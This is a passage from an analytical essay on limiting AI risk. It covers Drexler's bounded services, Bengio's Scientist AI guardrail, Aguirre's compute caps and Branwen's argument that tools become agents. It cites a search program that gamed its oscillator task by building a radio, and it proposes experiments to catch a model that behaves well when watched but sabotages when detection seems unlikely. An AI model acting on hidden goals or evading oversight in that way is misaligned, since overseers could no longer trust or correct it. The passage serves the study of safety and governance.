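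Narrow programs can nevertheless reach their goals in ways their builders never considered. Krakovna describes a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a configurable circuit board. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from neighbouring computers. The program had tried many circuits and kept whatever scored well, without any plan to leave its task. Anyone who relies on narrowness therefore has to check what the system can physically affect as well as what it is for.

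### Three ways to stay below the threshold

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence from all reaching high levels in the same system, because such a system could do people's work without their help and so could replace its overseers as well as assist them. A system that lacks any one of the three still needs people. A brilliant protein-folding program needs someone to decide what to do with the protein, and a general adviser that can't act needs someone to carry out its advice.

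Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, with strict liability for systems that combine the three properties. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence because large data centres are hard to hide, but it is only an indirect measure of what a system can do. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, after three years a fixed cap would permit systems that once needed 27 times the cap, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it. Narayanan considers a ban on closed-loop self-improvement more important and more workable than a limit on computing power. To enforce such a ban, inspectors would need to see inside companies' research, which is harder than counting chips.

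Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, suggested another arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought AI would and should develop as a large collection of specialised services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. Separate services might design chips, translate text or build new services. Together they could do anything a general superintelligence could, but no single system would have a long-term goal. A service that designs a bridge completes its task when it delivers the drawings, so running any longer would not further its goal. People would choose between competing designs, and other services would check them for flaws. Drexler thought AI research could be automated the same way, so that AI would keep improving without any system improving itself.

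In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories. The system would have no lasting goals or means of pursuing them. It could help human scientists and also serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

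The weighing of theories matters for safety. Suppose one theory has a 90 per cent chance of being true and implies that an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a 10 per cent chance of being true and implies a 30 per cent chance of harm. A system that used only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent. Using both gives:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, or about 3 per cent

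A guardrail with a 1 per cent limit would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second. The method works only if the system includes the rival theory among its hypotheses and gives it a reasonable weight. No one yet knows how to build a system that does this across all of science. Using Scientist AI to supervise agents also means accepting that the agents will exist.

### Why tools turn into agents

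The main objection to all three proposals is that people will turn such systems from tools into agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which Turchin and Denkenberger cite when they warn that supposedly passive systems could develop some form of agency. Branwen argues that anyone who lets a system act will be faster and cheaper than a rival whose system only advises, because a person has to read, judge and carry out the advice. Branwen also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system learns more from the same resources when it chooses which data to study, which experiment to run or what to calculate next.

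The economic half has held up well. Amazon's assistant went from setting timers to shopping, and chatbots that could only write text became agents that run commands. The half about learning also has some support. Developers now train models by having them attempt long tasks and rewarding success, although people still choose most of the tasks.

Many AI tools have not become agents, however. A speech recogniser still only produces text, and a program that predicts protein shapes gives its users what they need without acting on its predictions. Agency is worthwhile when the next step is routine and frequent, and mistakes do little harm. Customers and regulators may prefer to keep a person in charge when a mistake would be serious or somebody has to answer for it. Branwen therefore identifies a strong pressure towards agency, but one that laws, liability and insurance can limit in some fields.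 Mitchell and colleagues' proposed ban on fully autonomous agents would counter it directly.

A non-agentic system is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can put it in the same kind of loop as a language model and ask it at each step which action would best achieve a goal. This would work on Scientist AI unless its operators refused such questions or controlled who could connect it to other software. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could misuse their system this way, even though its design removes the danger that the system itself starts pursuing a goal.

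A similar worry applies to Drexler's services. If one service plans, another remembers and a third acts, the combination may behave like a single general agent even though each part is narrow. Drexler can reply that the danger comes from how people connect the parts. Services with no shared memory or lasting goal can't pursue a joint plan for long, and services from rival makers can check each other. These checks weaken if the services all run on the same underlying model, since copies tend to fail on the same tasks. The flash crash shows that separate programs can do damage together without any joint plan. An exchange could stop that with a five-second pause, but this would not work on a combination that anticipated the pause and planned around it.

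Experts seem to take such combinations seriously. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) surveyed specialists on 47 possible conditions of AI's future. Respondents were confident in a world of many interacting agents and less certain about a single powerful one. The survey predates today's agents and records only opinion, but it is a reason not to judge safety one system at a time.

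Competition makes a threshold especially hard to respect. Suppose 20 developers could build a forbidden system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent

If harm grows gradually with the number of such systems, persuading half the developers to hold back cuts the expected harm in half. If a single system is enough to cause an irreversible loss, persuading the same half lowers the chance of that loss only to about 40 per cent. Partial measures can therefore substantially reduce a gradual risk, but preventing a 
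threshold from being crossed requires nearly complete compliance. Drexler and Bengio propose making the safer systems good enough that fewer people want the dangerous kind. This would help most in fields such as medicine and science, where users mainly want an answer, and least in war and trading, where they want speed.

### What would favour each side

A long record without a catastrophe can't show whether the risk grows gradually or crosses a threshold, because both sides expect such a record until any threshold is crossed. The useful observations are those the two sides predict differently before that point.

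The calculation about the off-switch suggests an experiment in which researchers give a model the same task many times and vary only how likely it appears that anyone is watching. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, or worsened slightly and at random, that would count against hidden goals. If it behaved perfectly under observation but turned to sabotage once the apparent chance of detection fell below some level, and the sabotage served the same goal across unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence for the threshold view. The model must not recognise the experiment, which is increasingly difficult to arrange, so evidence from the model's internal workings or from ordinary use would be stronger.

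The time between comparable advances is a better measure of the speed of progress than the share of code that AI writes. Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, yet products reach users only moderately faster and are not clearly better. If AI research follows the same pattern as automation approaches 100 per cent, that will support the view that risk grows gradually. But if several advances in a row each take about half as long as the one before, institutions will have little chance to adapt, however fast or slowly hospitals adopt AI. A company that let an AI system design, train and approve its own successor without human decisions would have crossed the line that Narayanan himself draws.

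Accident records could also help show whether risk grows gradually or crosses a threshold. If it grows gradually, a serious failure should usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, and fixes should keep working in the next, stronger model. A severe failure without smaller ones before it, or a model that had learned to get around an earlier fix, would suggest that learning from accidents was starting to fail. Outsiders can check this only if companies report small failures promptly.

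The case for staying narrow depends largely on what people do when both narrow and general systems are available. If hospitals, laboratories and engineering firms keep buying specialised tools after capable general agents have become cheap, the pressure Branwen describes is weaker than it looks. If they connect those tools to a general planner within a year or two, as Amazon did with its assistant, then a rule that covers only what a developer sells will not cover most of the agents in use.
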